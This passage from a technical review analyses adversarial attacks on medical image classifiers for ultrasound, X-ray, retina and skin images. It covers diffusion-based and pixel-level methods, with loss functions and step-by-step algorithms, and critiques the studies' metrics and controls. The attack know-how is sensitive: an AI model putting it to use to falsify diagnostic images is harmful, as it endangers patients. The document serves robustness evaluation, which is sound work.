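A diffusion attack uses the classifier's score for each attempt to choose the next one, whereas an editor's unrequested changes affect the classifier's answer only by chance. If a faint change in texture lowers the score for pneumonia, the attack will find and strengthen it. Attacks are therefore much better than edits at producing errors, but they rarely reveal which feature caused them.

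In *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers of breast ultrasound images. They used three public collections, the largest of which has 1,875 images of tumours with biopsy results. Pal and colleagues used nearly the same method on chest X-rays.

### How the search works

Both attacks start from a real image and repeat these steps:

1. Encode the image into the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model.
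2. Add a little random noise to the latent.
3. Turn a short sentence into vectors with the text encoder, and have the denoising network predict the noise from the noisy latent and those vectors.
4. Remove the predicted noise in a single step and decode the result into an image.
5. Run that image through the classifier and compute a loss, which is lower the more wrong the classifier is.
6. Adjust the text encoder's weights to reduce the loss, leaving the diffusion model and the classifier unchanged.

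Step 4 uses the one-step estimate of the clean image because an ordinary classifier was never trained on noisy images and can't score them reliably. With so little noise, the estimate stays sharp.

Medghalchi and colleagues run 500 rounds for each ultrasound image, which takes about three minutes. Their attack and the one by Pal and colleagues both keep the image with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original. Pal and colleagues choose only among images that fooled the classifier. The algorithm printed by Medghalchi and colleagues has no such check. As printed, it would often keep an image from the first few rounds, before the attack had any effect, so the actual code presumably does check.

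### The loss functions

For ultrasound, the loss is

L = −10¹⁰ × CE(f(x_adv), y) + ‖ε − ε̂‖²

where x_adv is the altered image, y is the correct diagnosis, ε is the noise that the program added and ε̂ is the noise that the network predicted. CE is cross-entropy, which here equals −log of the probability given to the correct diagnosis. Training a classifier reduces it, and the minus sign makes the attack increase it. The squared noise error is there to keep the image similar to the original.

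For X-rays with a single disease, Pal and colleagues flip the label (y_target = 1 − y) and train towards the wrong answer:

L = −y_target log ŷ − (1 − y_target) log(1 − ŷ)

where ŷ is the predicted probability of disease.

When the classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the flipped-label loss with respect to the logit has a size of 0.99, while that of the reversed cross-entropy, before the factor of 10¹⁰, has a size of only 0.01. At a probability of 0.01, the two sizes are swapped. The ultrasound attack, which uses the reversed cross-entropy, therefore gets its smallest gradient from this term when the classifier is confident and correct, which may be why the researchers multiply it by such a large number. The loss also keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so the cross-entropy term doesn't stop the search at the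 smallest change that works.

When the classifier predicts 15 labels at once, Pal and colleagues also reverse the cross-entropy:

L = Σ_c [y_c log ŷ_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − ŷ_c)] + L_perc

L_perc is a perceptual loss, which compares the internal features that a separate network, VGG19, computes for the two images. The sum covers all 15 labels, so the attack is optimised both to hide the diseases that are present and to raise the scores of those that are absent. But it counts as successful once the classifier misses every originally positive label, regardless of the others. In Pal and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled an effusion as emphysema, and three "No Finding" X-rays as consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart.

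### Why little noise means little change

The text can affect the image only through the predicted noise. Substituting the formula for the noisy latent into the one-step estimate gives

ẑ_0 = z_0 + √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) (ε − ε̂)

With a perfect noise prediction, the original latent comes back unchanged. If different text vectors change the predicted noise by Δε̂, the recovered latent shifts by

Δẑ_0 = −√((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) Δε̂

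With ᾱ = 0.9, √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) is 0.333, so a change of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the latent by about −0.033. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ reaches 0.9 at roughly step 100 of 1,000. The same change shifts the latent by about −0.018 at step 50 and −0.34 at step 500.

Medghalchi and colleagues pick a random step between 0 and 50 in each round, which adds little noise to the image. They cite earlier work showing that the text has less influence on the predicted noise when the image contains little noise. Both effects keep the altered image close to the original. The attack then keeps the closest image, so it probably tends to select attempts with especially little noise.

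A small shift in the latent doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis stays the same. Low noise levels mostly affect edges and fine texture, and the sign of disease may be a fine edge. Medghalchi and colleagues compare the resulting changes to the effect of a different ultrasound frequency or probe angle. The analogy is reasonable, but a direct test would compare the altered images with real scans of the same tumour at different settings.

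### Changing the amount of noise and the loss

Medghalchi and colleagues tested variations of their attack on one classifier, a ResNet34 trained on the BUSI collection of 780 ultrasound images.

| Version | Success rate | LPIPS | SSIM | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 noise steps, both loss terms | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 43.03 | 178 |
| Up to 50 steps, no noise-prediction term | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 43.58 | 178 |
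| Up to 20 steps, both loss terms | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 49.97 | 98 |
| Up to 100 steps, both loss terms | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 38.06 | 280 |

Limiting the noise to 20 steps made the attack fail more often, as one would expect from the formula for the latent shift. Going from 50 to 100 steps improved only the FID and took over 50% longer, so the researchers chose 50.

Removing the noise-prediction term made almost no difference. In principle the term should matter, because the squared change in the latent is exactly (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ times the squared noise error, but its weight is so small that it can hardly influence the search. If the cross-entropy is 1 and the noise error is 0.1, the loss adds 0.1 to −10,000,000,000. Medghalchi and colleagues show an ultrasound image with more streaks when the term is removed, but the random noise in each run could easily cause such a difference in a single example.

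The 20-step version adds less noise, which should keep its images closer to the originals. Its LPIPS did improve, but its SSIM got worse. LPIPS fell by 17% and SSIM by 12%, similar to the 14% fall in the success rate. This would happen if the averages counted failed attacks as zero, although the paper reports that they include only successful ones. If failed attacks were counted as zero, the successful images from the two versions were about equally similar to their originals.

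The times are also hard to explain. The printed algorithm runs the denoising network once per round, regardless of the amount of noise, so all four versions should take about the same time.

None of the four versions is an identity reconstruction. One would be especially useful here because Pal and colleagues used Stable Diffusion without adapting it to ultrasound. They also report no ablations and don't state how much noise they add.

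### What happens to the text

The ultrasound attack starts from the prompt "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast", or the equivalent for a benign tumour or no tumour. It keeps the wording fixed and changes the text encoder, which changes the vectors produced from those words. By the end, "malignant" may produce vectors that no English phrase would have produced before the attack. Pal and colleagues use the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up token with no meaning of its own.

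Medghalchi and colleagues argue that clinical terms in the prompt help keep the images clinically accurate. This is doubtful, because neither loss function rewards vectors for describing something clinical. They also note that "benign" isn't in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so the model probably represented the term poorly from the start.

When RadEdit removes a pneumothorax, the prompt and mask specify the intended change, so a radiologist can check whether it happened. The optimised vectors don't specify a change that a radiologist could check. A successful attack shows that the classifier can be wrong about an image very similar to the original, but finding out which feature misled it requires comparing the two images.

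### How much access an attacker needs

To compute the gradient of the loss in step 6, the program works backwards from the classifier's output through all its layers, then through the decoder and the denoising network to the text encoder. The attacker therefore needs the classifier's weights (white-box access). The classifier is "frozen" only in the sense that the attack doesn't change it. The attacker also needs the correct diagnosis and a way to replace the image before it reaches the classifier. Pal and colleagues mention compromising image-processing systems and tampering with files in transit between systems as ways to do this.

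The developers of an open classifier can easily run such an attack as a safety test. An outsider would find it much harder to attack a proprietary product, such as the skin classifiers that Winkler's group tested. The outsider could attack a substitute network and hope that the altered images also fool the real one, but Pal and colleagues leave testing whether this works to future work.

Some diffusion attacks need much less access to the classifier. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) describes an attack that uses only a yes-or-no answer to whether the prediction is wrong. The attack tries up to 50 random noise patterns at a given noise level, makes a one-step estimate of the denoised image from each, and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong. It then makes small random changes to the noise, keeping a change only if the image moves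 closer to the original and still fools the classifier. Finally, it denoises the image fully and checks that the classifier is still wrong, because full denoising can undo the attack. Wang and Cullina tested the attack on everyday photographs from ImageNet, so how well it works on medical images is unknown.

### Searching over pixels or latents

The text encoder isn't the only part that an attack can adjust. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, adjust the pixels, starting from a standard pixel-level attack called projected gradient descent (PGD):

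x^{i+1} = P[x^i + η sign(∇ ℓ(f(x^i), y))]

Each round changes every pixel by a small amount η in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss ℓ. The projection P then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a fixed limit from its original value. Xue and colleagues use ten rounds, with steps of 2 brightness levels out of 255 and a limit of 16.

Their version, Diff-PGD, adds noise to the current image and denoises it before the classifier sees it. It computes the loss on the denoised image but applies the gradient to the pixels of the current image. A speckled pattern that denoising would erase has no effect on the loss, so the search favours changes that survive denoising. Diff-PGD produces both the adjusted image, which stays within the pixel limit but looks noisier, and its denoised version, which looks more natural but may exceed the limit.

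Diff-PGD takes a lot of time and memory because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, so Xue and colleagues use only three steps. They also found that replacing the gradient through these steps with a constant halved the time and reduced memory use by 75%, while the success rate stayed high.

The diffusion model's training limits how natural the denoised images can look. Xue and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, and Medghalchi and colleagues kept the ImageNet settings when they ran Diff-PGD on ultrasound for comparison. A model trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to produce realistic ultrasound speckle, which might partly explain the textured noise that Medghalchi and colleagues saw in the Diff-PGD results.

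Other attacks adjust the latent itself. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of diffusion attacks, describes DiffAttack, which inverts the image with DDIM and then changes the noisy latent to cause a misclassification. An extra loss term preserves the diffusion model's self-attention, and therefore the picture's layout. *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits such changes to the main object, which it locates from the model's attention to the object's name. This protects the background in photographs of birds, but in a medical image the main object would often be the lesion, where a change is most likely to alter the correct diagnosis.

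### Rewriting the radiology report

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) change the clinical description instead. They worked with a radiologist to define 17 concepts, such as "nodule" and "pleural fluid", and recorded which ones appear in each chest X-ray's report. Their program changes the concepts at random and rewrites the report by removing sentences and inserting others from real reports. A version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on chest X-rays then generates a new image from the rewritten report.

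The researchers call this a black-box attack, but the program never queries the classifier while making an image, so it doesn't search for errors. The generator receives only text, so the new image shows a different chest and isn't quite an edit.

The program makes two kinds of change. In the first, it swaps one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease, leaving the correct diagnosis unchanged. Seven classifiers got an average of 47.3% of these images wrong. In the second, it adds signs of another disease, which changes the correct answer. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if the old and new labels were the classifier's top two, and the error rate was 88.2%. About 56% of these images came from healthy X-rays. For those images, the rule taken literally requires the classifier to rank both "healthy" and the added disease above everything else, which makes no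 medical sense.

Even the 47.3% is hard to interpret. The classifiers already made many errors on real X-rays, where their average AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. On the generated images, all seven averaged between 0.52 and 0.55, close to chance. One likely reason that good and mediocre classifiers did almost equally badly is that many of the images don't clearly show the disease in the report. Images generated from the unaltered reports would have tested this. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that classifiers that resist conventional attacks can still be vulnerable to clinical changes, but without that control, the errors may be due more to the generator than to the classifiers.

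### Guidance from ordinary and robust classifiers

Guidance from a classifier can also produce images that really do show the other diagnosis. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, wanted to show how a healthy person's retina would look with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Their starting point is the classifier guidance formula, which Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, write as

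μ_t = μ_θ(x_t, t) + s Σ_θ(x_t, t) ∇ log p(y | x_t)

Here μ_θ and Σ_θ are the mean and covariance of the model's next denoising step, p(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability for the target class y, and s sets the guidance strength. As in the attacks above, the classifier scores the one-step estimate of the clean image rather than x_t.

An attacker could use the same formula to make an adversarial example, which changes the classifier's answer without changing the true class. Väth and colleagues define a counterfactual, by contrast, as a realistic example of the new class. To tell the two apart with little effort, they check whether a group of other classifiers also predicts the new class.

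Ilanchezian and colleagues compared guidance from an ordinarily trained classifier with guidance from an adversarially trained one, which is also penalised during training for changing its answer when an attack makes tiny changes to the image. When they added disease to images of healthy retinas, the ordinary classifier's guidance produced hardly noticeable lesions, while the adversarially trained classifier's guidance produced clearly visible ones that resembled bleeding and small bulges in the blood vessels.

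An ordinary classifier's gradient points towards whatever changes its output fastest, which is often a faint pattern with no medical meaning. Adversarial training makes such patterns much less effective, so altering visible signs of disease becomes the easier way to change the output. With either kind of classifier, the program could make substantial visible changes because it started from an image halfway to pure noise, although a penalty kept the result close to the original.

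The contrast was weaker when images of diseased retinas were changed to look healthy. The lesions disappeared even under ordinary guidance, because the diffusion model tended to remove them by itself. An attack meant to make a classifier miss a disease could therefore also remove some signs of the disease from the image, especially if it adds a lot of noise.

Adversarial training lowered the retinal classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.0%, and its balanced accuracy, the average over the healthy and diseased classes, from 80.7% to 74.4%. The researchers therefore combined the robust classifier with the ordinary one through cone projection, which uses the robust classifier's gradient but limits its angle from the ordinary classifier's gradient. Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 of the resulting images with 78% accuracy, compared with 81% for 20 real ones. This is good evidence that the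 lesions were meaningful, although the researchers had chosen generated images that most viewers in an earlier test had taken for real.

These results suggest that the changes in the ultrasound and X-ray attacks were nearly invisible in large part because of the classifiers, most of which had ordinary training, and not only because the attacks used text or a diffusion model. They also complicate tests of adversarially trained classifiers. If the easiest way to change such a classifier's diagnosis is to add or remove real signs of disease, some "successful" attacks will produce images that the classifier diagnoses correctly.

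### Attacks on skin classifiers

There seem to be few, if any, published diffusion attacks on skin lesion classifiers. Pal and colleagues describe diffusion attacks as relatively underexplored across medical imaging. The nearest example for skin is *Medical image classification attack based on texture manipulation*, which tests an attack on chest X-rays and dermoscopic images of melanoma. The attack changes image texture with generative adversarial networks instead of a diffusion model.

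Diffusion research on skin images has mostly used generative edits. Rahman and colleagues, for example, ran concept sweeps, and they cite Varshney and colleagues, who used latent diffusion to make counterfactual images for a classifier trained on ISIC images. Neither group searched for undetected errors, so the rise in melanoma scores with ink, rulers and darker pigment doesn't show how easily a diffusion attack would fool the same classifiers.

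Such an attack is technically possible on ISIC, because the text-guided method needs only images, diagnoses and the classifier's weights, which are all available. Judging the results would be harder, because an attack could probably succeed by making the lesion slightly darker or lighter, which can itself change the correct diagnosis.

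## How diffusion attacks compare with pixel-level attacks

Researchers have tested pixel-level attacks on skin classifiers for years, but diffusion attacks on them are rare. Pixel-level attacks need no generative model, and the main ultrasound and X-ray studies used them as baselines. Diffusion attacks outperformed them in both studies, partly because the pixel-level attacks did surprisingly badly.

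### Three pixel-level attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value once. It works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the classifier's loss, then moves the value by a fixed amount ε in that direction. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) gives the formula as

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x), y))

where f is the classifier, ℓ is the loss and y is the correct diagnosis.

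The limit ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is hard to see. Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them: a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the logit changes by 0.001 for each unit of change in any one value. With ε = 0.01, FGSM changes every value in the direction that pushes the logit the same way, which moves it by 1.5. Random noise of the same size raises the logit about as often as it lowers it, so most of the effect cancels and the typical shift is about 0.004.

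Projected gradient descent (PGD), the starting point for Diff-PGD, takes many smaller steps instead, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping every value within ε of the original. It usually starts from a random point within that limit, and researchers often run it several times from different points. With the same ε, PGD should do better than FGSM, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites work showing that it is substantially stronger. In the face-photograph experiments in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, with ε = 0.18, FGSM fooled an undefended network on 76.3% of images and PGD fooled it on all of them.

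The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit in its usual form. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), it minimises the size of the change together with a measure of the classifier's margin. A common version finds the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j, 0)

where z_y is the logit of the correct diagnosis, the z_j are the logits of the others, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is positive while the correct diagnosis has the highest logit and becomes zero once another diagnosis catches up. After that, the attack gains nothing by making the classifier more wrong, so it works on making the change smaller.

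### Pixel-level attacks on skin classifiers

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a melanoma classifier on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions from HAM10000, then attacked it with FGSM on 342 test images, half of them melanomas. At ε = 0.01, the attack reduced accuracy from 0.848 (290 correct) to 0.085 (29 correct).

Attia and Mukherjee apply their ε to normalised pixel values, which are rescaled before they reach the network. If they used the usual settings for this type of network, 0.01 is only about 0.6 of one brightness level. Accuracy fell to 0.213 even at ε = 0.001, or about 0.06 of a level under the same assumption. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase a change that small, because the file stores only whole levels. To use this attack in practice, someone would have to alter the pixel values in the software after it had opened the file.

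FGSM looked weaker as its perturbation limit ε grew. Accuracy was 0.105 at ε = 0.03, 0.377 at 0.05 and 0.500 at 0.10. Half the test set is melanoma, so a classifier that gave every image the same answer would score 0.500, and the noise may well have had that effect. But an attacker who may change each value by 0.10 may also change it by only 0.01, so the worst-case accuracy at 0.10 can't be higher than the 0.085 measured at 0.01. FGSM overshoots because it always uses the whole limit.

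PGD does not have this problem. In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wasserman (2022) used it on a skin classifier that had an accuracy of 0.905 before the attack. Accuracy fell by 24% at ε = 0.00125 and was worse than chance at 0.005. At 0.01, the classifier got every image wrong. When Wasserman magnified the changes to the images, they formed a dense ring around the lesion, with few changes in the middle.

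The same type of network, trained to detect a pneumothorax, still had an accuracy of 0.805 at ε = 0.32, which allows every pixel to change by almost a third of the range from black to white. That accuracy seems implausibly high for an undefended classifier. The attack probably failed to find a useful gradient, since a different network trained on the same X-rays performed worse than chance once ε passed 0.00125.

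All of these attacks need the classifier's weights. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, tested attacks that work without them. They altered images from ISIC 2018 and ISIC 2024 with uniform random noise, noise shaped by a Gaussian mask, or noise guided by an automatic outline of the lesion. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by up to 50%.

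The effects of random noise on a classifier's output mostly cancel out, so the noise generally has to be much stronger than an FGSM change to have the same effect. Tests with random noise are therefore closer to tests of ordinary image corruption than to a search for the classifier's weaknesses. Strong noise on the lesion can also hide the structures a dermatologist would look for, in which case a wrong answer is partly due to the degraded image.

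### Searching for a harmful colour balance

An attacker can search for changes in colour balance, and a camera can also produce them by accident. In *Clinically Relevant Vulnerabilities of Deep Machine Learning Systems for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2021), Xinyi Du-Harpur and colleagues looked for small changes in colour balance, and for rotations, that would make a classifier confuse melanomas with moles. They wanted a more clinically relevant attack than pixel-level perturbations, which they thought were very unlikely to arise by chance in a clinic.

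A simple colour-balance change multiplies the red, green and blue values of the whole image by three numbers:

x′_R = g_R x_R, x′_G = g_G x_G, x′_B = g_B x_B

A search over these three numbers has far less freedom than a search over 150,528 pixel values. If it still finds an error, ordinary variation has a realistic chance of causing the same error. For example, if the harmful settings fill 5% of the range that cameras and lamps normally produce, and every setting in that range is equally likely, the classifier will misclassify about one in 20 photographs of that lesion without any attacker.

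The search found settings that changed the diagnosis. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) reports that the classifier had similar weaknesses after the researchers retrained it on different data. Accuracy also varied between pictures from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, which the researchers attribute partly to colour balance. This agrees with DeGrave and colleagues' finding that fixed colour shifts, chosen without any search, changed melanoma scores for ISIC images.

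Changes in colour balance are also easier to judge than pixel noise, because anyone can see whether the altered photograph plausibly shows the same lesion under a different lamp. A large shift could still make the lesion look like a different disease, for instance by adding or hiding a blue-whitish veil, so the search needs a separate limit on the three colour-balance values.

### The ultrasound comparison

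Medghalchi and colleagues compared Prompt2Perturb with FGSM, PGD and Diff-PGD, the attack that denoises its altered pixels with a diffusion model. They attacked only images that the classifier had got right. These are the results for DenseNet121, a common type of network, on the BUSI ultrasound images:

| Attack | Success rate | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-PGD | 1.00 | 111.0 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
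| Prompt2Perturb | 0.98 | 45.8 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 123.5 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| PGD | 0.57 | 378.6 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The researchers repeated this with three networks on three collections of ultrasound images, nine combinations in all. Diff-PGD had the highest success rate in eight of them and Prompt2Perturb in one. FGSM succeeded more often than Prompt2Perturb in two combinations, both on the small UDIAT collection. Prompt2Perturb's main advantage was image quality, with the lowest FID in all nine combinations and the lowest LPIPS in seven.

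Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee this quality. Diff-PGD's LPIPS of 0.30 is closer to FGSM's 0.40 than to Prompt2Perturb's 0.13. Medghalchi and colleagues also found that Diff-PGD images got worse as the classifier's confidence in the correct answer rose. In their example of a malignant tumour, Diff-PGD left a visible noise pattern, while the Prompt2Perturb image stayed close to the original.

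### The X-ray comparison

Pal and colleagues added the Carlini–Wagner attack and measured the classifiers' AUROC instead of a success rate. Their single-disease task was to detect atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

| Attack | Atelectasis, DenseNet | Atelectasis, ResNet | Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 15 labels, DenseNet | 15 labels, ResNet | 15 labels, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
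| None | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| FGSM | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.649 | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.450 | 0.689 | 0.534 | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.508 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.389 | 0.565 | 0.403 | 0.488 | 0.453 | 0.444 |

The diffusion attack lowered the AUROC most in every column. The gap was largest for ResNet and EfficientNet on atelectasis, where FGSM and PGD barely lowered the AUROC.

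An AUROC of 0.5 is not the worst possible result. An attack that reversed every prediction would give all the diseased images lower scores than all the healthy ones, for an AUROC of 0. Suppose an attack makes a classifier confidently wrong on a share s of both the diseased and the healthy images, and the classifier is confidently right on the rest. Pairs with two correct images count fully, pairs with two wrong images count for nothing, and mixed pairs are roughly ties, so

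AUROC ≈ (1 − s)² + ½ · 2s(1 − s) = 1 − s

By this rough guide, DenseNet misclassified about 61% of the atelectasis images under the diffusion attack, up from about 21% before it. The attack therefore seems to have failed on a large minority of the images. Pal and colleagues write that they kept the successful images for evaluation, but in the atelectasis task those images alone would give an AUROC of exactly 0, so the published figures must include failed attacks too.

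### Why the pixel-level attacks look too weak

In the ultrasound study, PGD did far worse than FGSM, with success rates of 0.16 to 0.57 across the nine combinations, compared with 0.49 to 0.98 for FGSM. FGSM had a higher perturbation limit (0.05, compared with 0.03 for PGD), which might explain a small lead but not one this large. PGD's 200 steps of 0.007 were enough to cross its allowed range many times over. Since PGD defeated Wasserman's skin classifier completely at ε = 0.01, a failure rate of up to 84% at 0.03 suggests a problem with the settings or the code.

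PGD's image quality suggests the same thing. In the results for DenseNet121 on BUSI, the PGD images had an SSIM of 0.45, compared with 0.81 for FGSM. The PGD images should have been closer to the originals, because PGD can't change any value by more than 0.03, while FGSM changes practically every value by 0.05.

PGD was also weaker than FGSM in three of the six columns for X-rays. Pal and colleagues don't give ε, the step size or the number of steps for any of the pixel-level attacks, so readers can't check whether PGD had a smaller limit than FGSM. They describe visible noise in both the FGSM and the PGD images, so the limits can't have been very strict. Even so, PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, so it was not a demanding test.

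There is also a mathematical reason to be suspicious when a pixel-level attack does worse than a diffusion attack. Suppose a diffusion attack finds an image that fools the classifier and differs from the original by at most r in every pixel. That image is also within the limit of a pixel-level attack with ε = r. With a perfect search, pixel-level attacks would therefore succeed at least as often as diffusion attacks at any given limit. If they succeed less often, either their limit was smaller or their search was worse.

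Weak attacks are a familiar problem in this field. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but one defence. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences, and 30 points for eight of those. Neither of the two medical comparisons included AutoAttack.

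Prompt2Perturb also searches more than FGSM. It makes 500 attempts on each image, each with fresh random noise, while FGSM takes one step. It would take little compute to give PGD several random starts and a perturbation limit large enough to fool the classifier on almost every image. The comparison could then focus on which attack changes the image least.

### Unequal measures of image quality

FGSM with ε = 0.05 uses the full perturbation limit even if a tenth of it would fool the classifier, whereas Prompt2Perturb makes many attempts and keeps the one closest to the original image. A fairer test would run FGSM on each image with gradually larger limits and stop at the first one that fools the classifier.

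On X-rays, most of the diffusion attack's apparent lead over pixel-level attacks in image similarity disappears when it is compared with Carlini–Wagner, which is designed to find a small change. Averaged over the tasks, LPIPS (lower is better) was 0.805 for FGSM, 0.608 for PGD, 0.240 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.167 for the diffusion attack. SSIM (higher is better) showed the same pattern, with 0.516 for FGSM, 0.849 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.908 for the diffusion attack.

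A diffusion attack has no limit (ε) on how much each pixel can change, so its changes can be large in places and still look natural. An extra streak of tissue texture might hardly affect the SSIM but far exceed a pixel limit of 0.03. Medghalchi and colleagues and Pal and colleagues already calculate the squared pixel difference when they choose the closest image. Reporting that difference and the largest change to any pixel would let readers compare all the attacks using the same measures.

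Medghalchi and colleagues measured quality only on images where the attack succeeded, so each attack's score comes from a different set of images. If PGD succeeds on 17% of the images and Diff-PGD on all of them, PGD's average covers only the images that were easiest for PGD to attack. FID also tends to be higher when there are fewer images, and a 17% success rate on UDIAT's 163 images leaves about 28. Measuring quality on the images where every attack succeeded would solve both problems.

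The averages themselves look doubtful. For PGD on UDIAT with DenseNet121, the SSIM of 0.11 would mean that the images barely resembled the originals, but the LPIPS of 0.07 would mean that they were almost identical. If the program counted failed attacks as zero, dividing both averages by the success rate of 0.17 would give 0.65 and 0.41, which are at least consistent with each other. The ultrasound results for different amounts of noise had a similar pattern. But this explanation fails for three of the 36 rows, where the SSIM is higher than the success rate, because dividing would give an SSIM above 1, which is impossible. The program may instead have entered a zero for every test fold in which an attack never succeeded.

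If the program did count failures as zero, correcting the averages would widen Prompt2Perturb's LPIPS advantage over PGD. On BUSI with DenseNet121, Prompt2Perturb's LPIPS would still be 0.13, while PGD's would rise from 0.29 to 0.51. But the correction would also raise PGD's SSIM from 0.45 to 0.79. Prompt2Perturb's LPIPS advantage over Diff-PGD is more reliable than either comparison with PGD, because both attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

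### How much the diffusion model contributes by itself

A pixel-level attack with ε = 0 returns the original image exactly, but a diffusion attack alters the image even when it leaves the text encoder unchanged. Testing the classifier on an identity reconstruction would show how much of the attack's success comes from this alteration.

Pal and colleagues' main results don't include a control in which the X-rays are reconstructed without an attack. DenseNet's AUROC for atelectasis fell by 0.404 under the diffusion attack and by 0.343 under Carlini–Wagner. If reconstruction alone had lowered the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.70, the diffusion attack's search would account for a drop of only about 0.31, and Carlini–Wagner would have been the more effective search. Nobody knows whether reconstruction alone lowers the AUROC to 0.70 or leaves it near 0.79.

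For EfficientNet, the diffusion attack beat Carlini–Wagner by 0.131, so the reconstruction would have to do more damage to reverse their ranking. It could, because Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder come from a general image model and the classifier was not very accurate to begin with.

The ultrasound study needs a slightly different control. Prompt2Perturb draws new noise in each of its 500 rounds, so an image that the classifier only just gets right might fail in one of them by chance. The control should therefore reconstruct each image 500 times without changing the text encoder, and count the images that the classifier gets wrong at least once. A single reconstruction per image would underestimate how many images fail by chance.

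### What the clinician saw

In the X-ray study by Pal and colleagues, the clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images in the atelectasis task, compared with 73.8% in the task with 15 labels. Medghalchi and colleagues report no such clinician reading for ultrasound, but Pal and colleagues give few details about theirs.

A single clinician appears to have read the images, since the researchers refer to "the clinician's diagnostic interpretation" and list adding more radiologists as future work. They don't give the number of images. The smallest counts that could produce these percentages are 47 out of 49 for atelectasis and 31 out of 42 for the 15 labels. With those counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 86% to 99% and 59% to 85%, respectively.

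The lower figure is hard to interpret without a repeat reading of the original X-rays, because radiologists don't always agree with themselves. Suppose a clinician who reads the same X-ray twice gives the same answer for each label 98% of the time, independently of the other labels. All 15 answers will then match in only 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74% of cases. If "unchanged" meant that every label stayed the same, this inconsistency could explain the whole result even if the attack never altered the apparent disease.

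The error could also go the other way. A clinician who sees two nearly identical X-rays side by side, and knows one is an altered copy, may be inclined to call the diagnosis unchanged. Reading the images separately, in random order and mixed with unaltered pairs, would deal with both problems.

If the clinician's changed diagnoses were correct, some of the classifier's changed answers in the 15-label task may have been correct too. A more useful measure is the share of images on which the classifier became wrong while the clinician's diagnosis stayed the same. This can't be calculated from two separate averages, because the clinician's rate of changed diagnoses among successful attacks alone could be above or below 26.2%.

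The clinician also assessed only the diffusion images. FGSM's speckled noise makes an X-ray look worse, but a doctor may still see the same disease through it, while a diffusion model's smooth changes may remove a faint sign of disease without the edit being noticeable. So although the diffusion images had better similarity scores, the study doesn't show which attack best preserved the diagnosis.

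*When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical models that describe images in words, includes a more even comparison. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, reviewed 30 cases for each type of image and rated three attacks on image quality and the potential harm of the changed text. In an equivalent test of X-ray attacks, several radiologists would diagnose diffusion-attacked images alongside FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner images and unattacked reconstructions.

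### Worst cases and ordinary images

Even a fair comparison of attacks would measure only how easily a search can make a classifier fail. In the earlier example, FGSM with ε = 0.01 easily changes the prediction for a lesion with a logit of −1. Random noise would have to produce a shift about 250 times its typical size to do the same, which has practically no chance of happening in a clinic.

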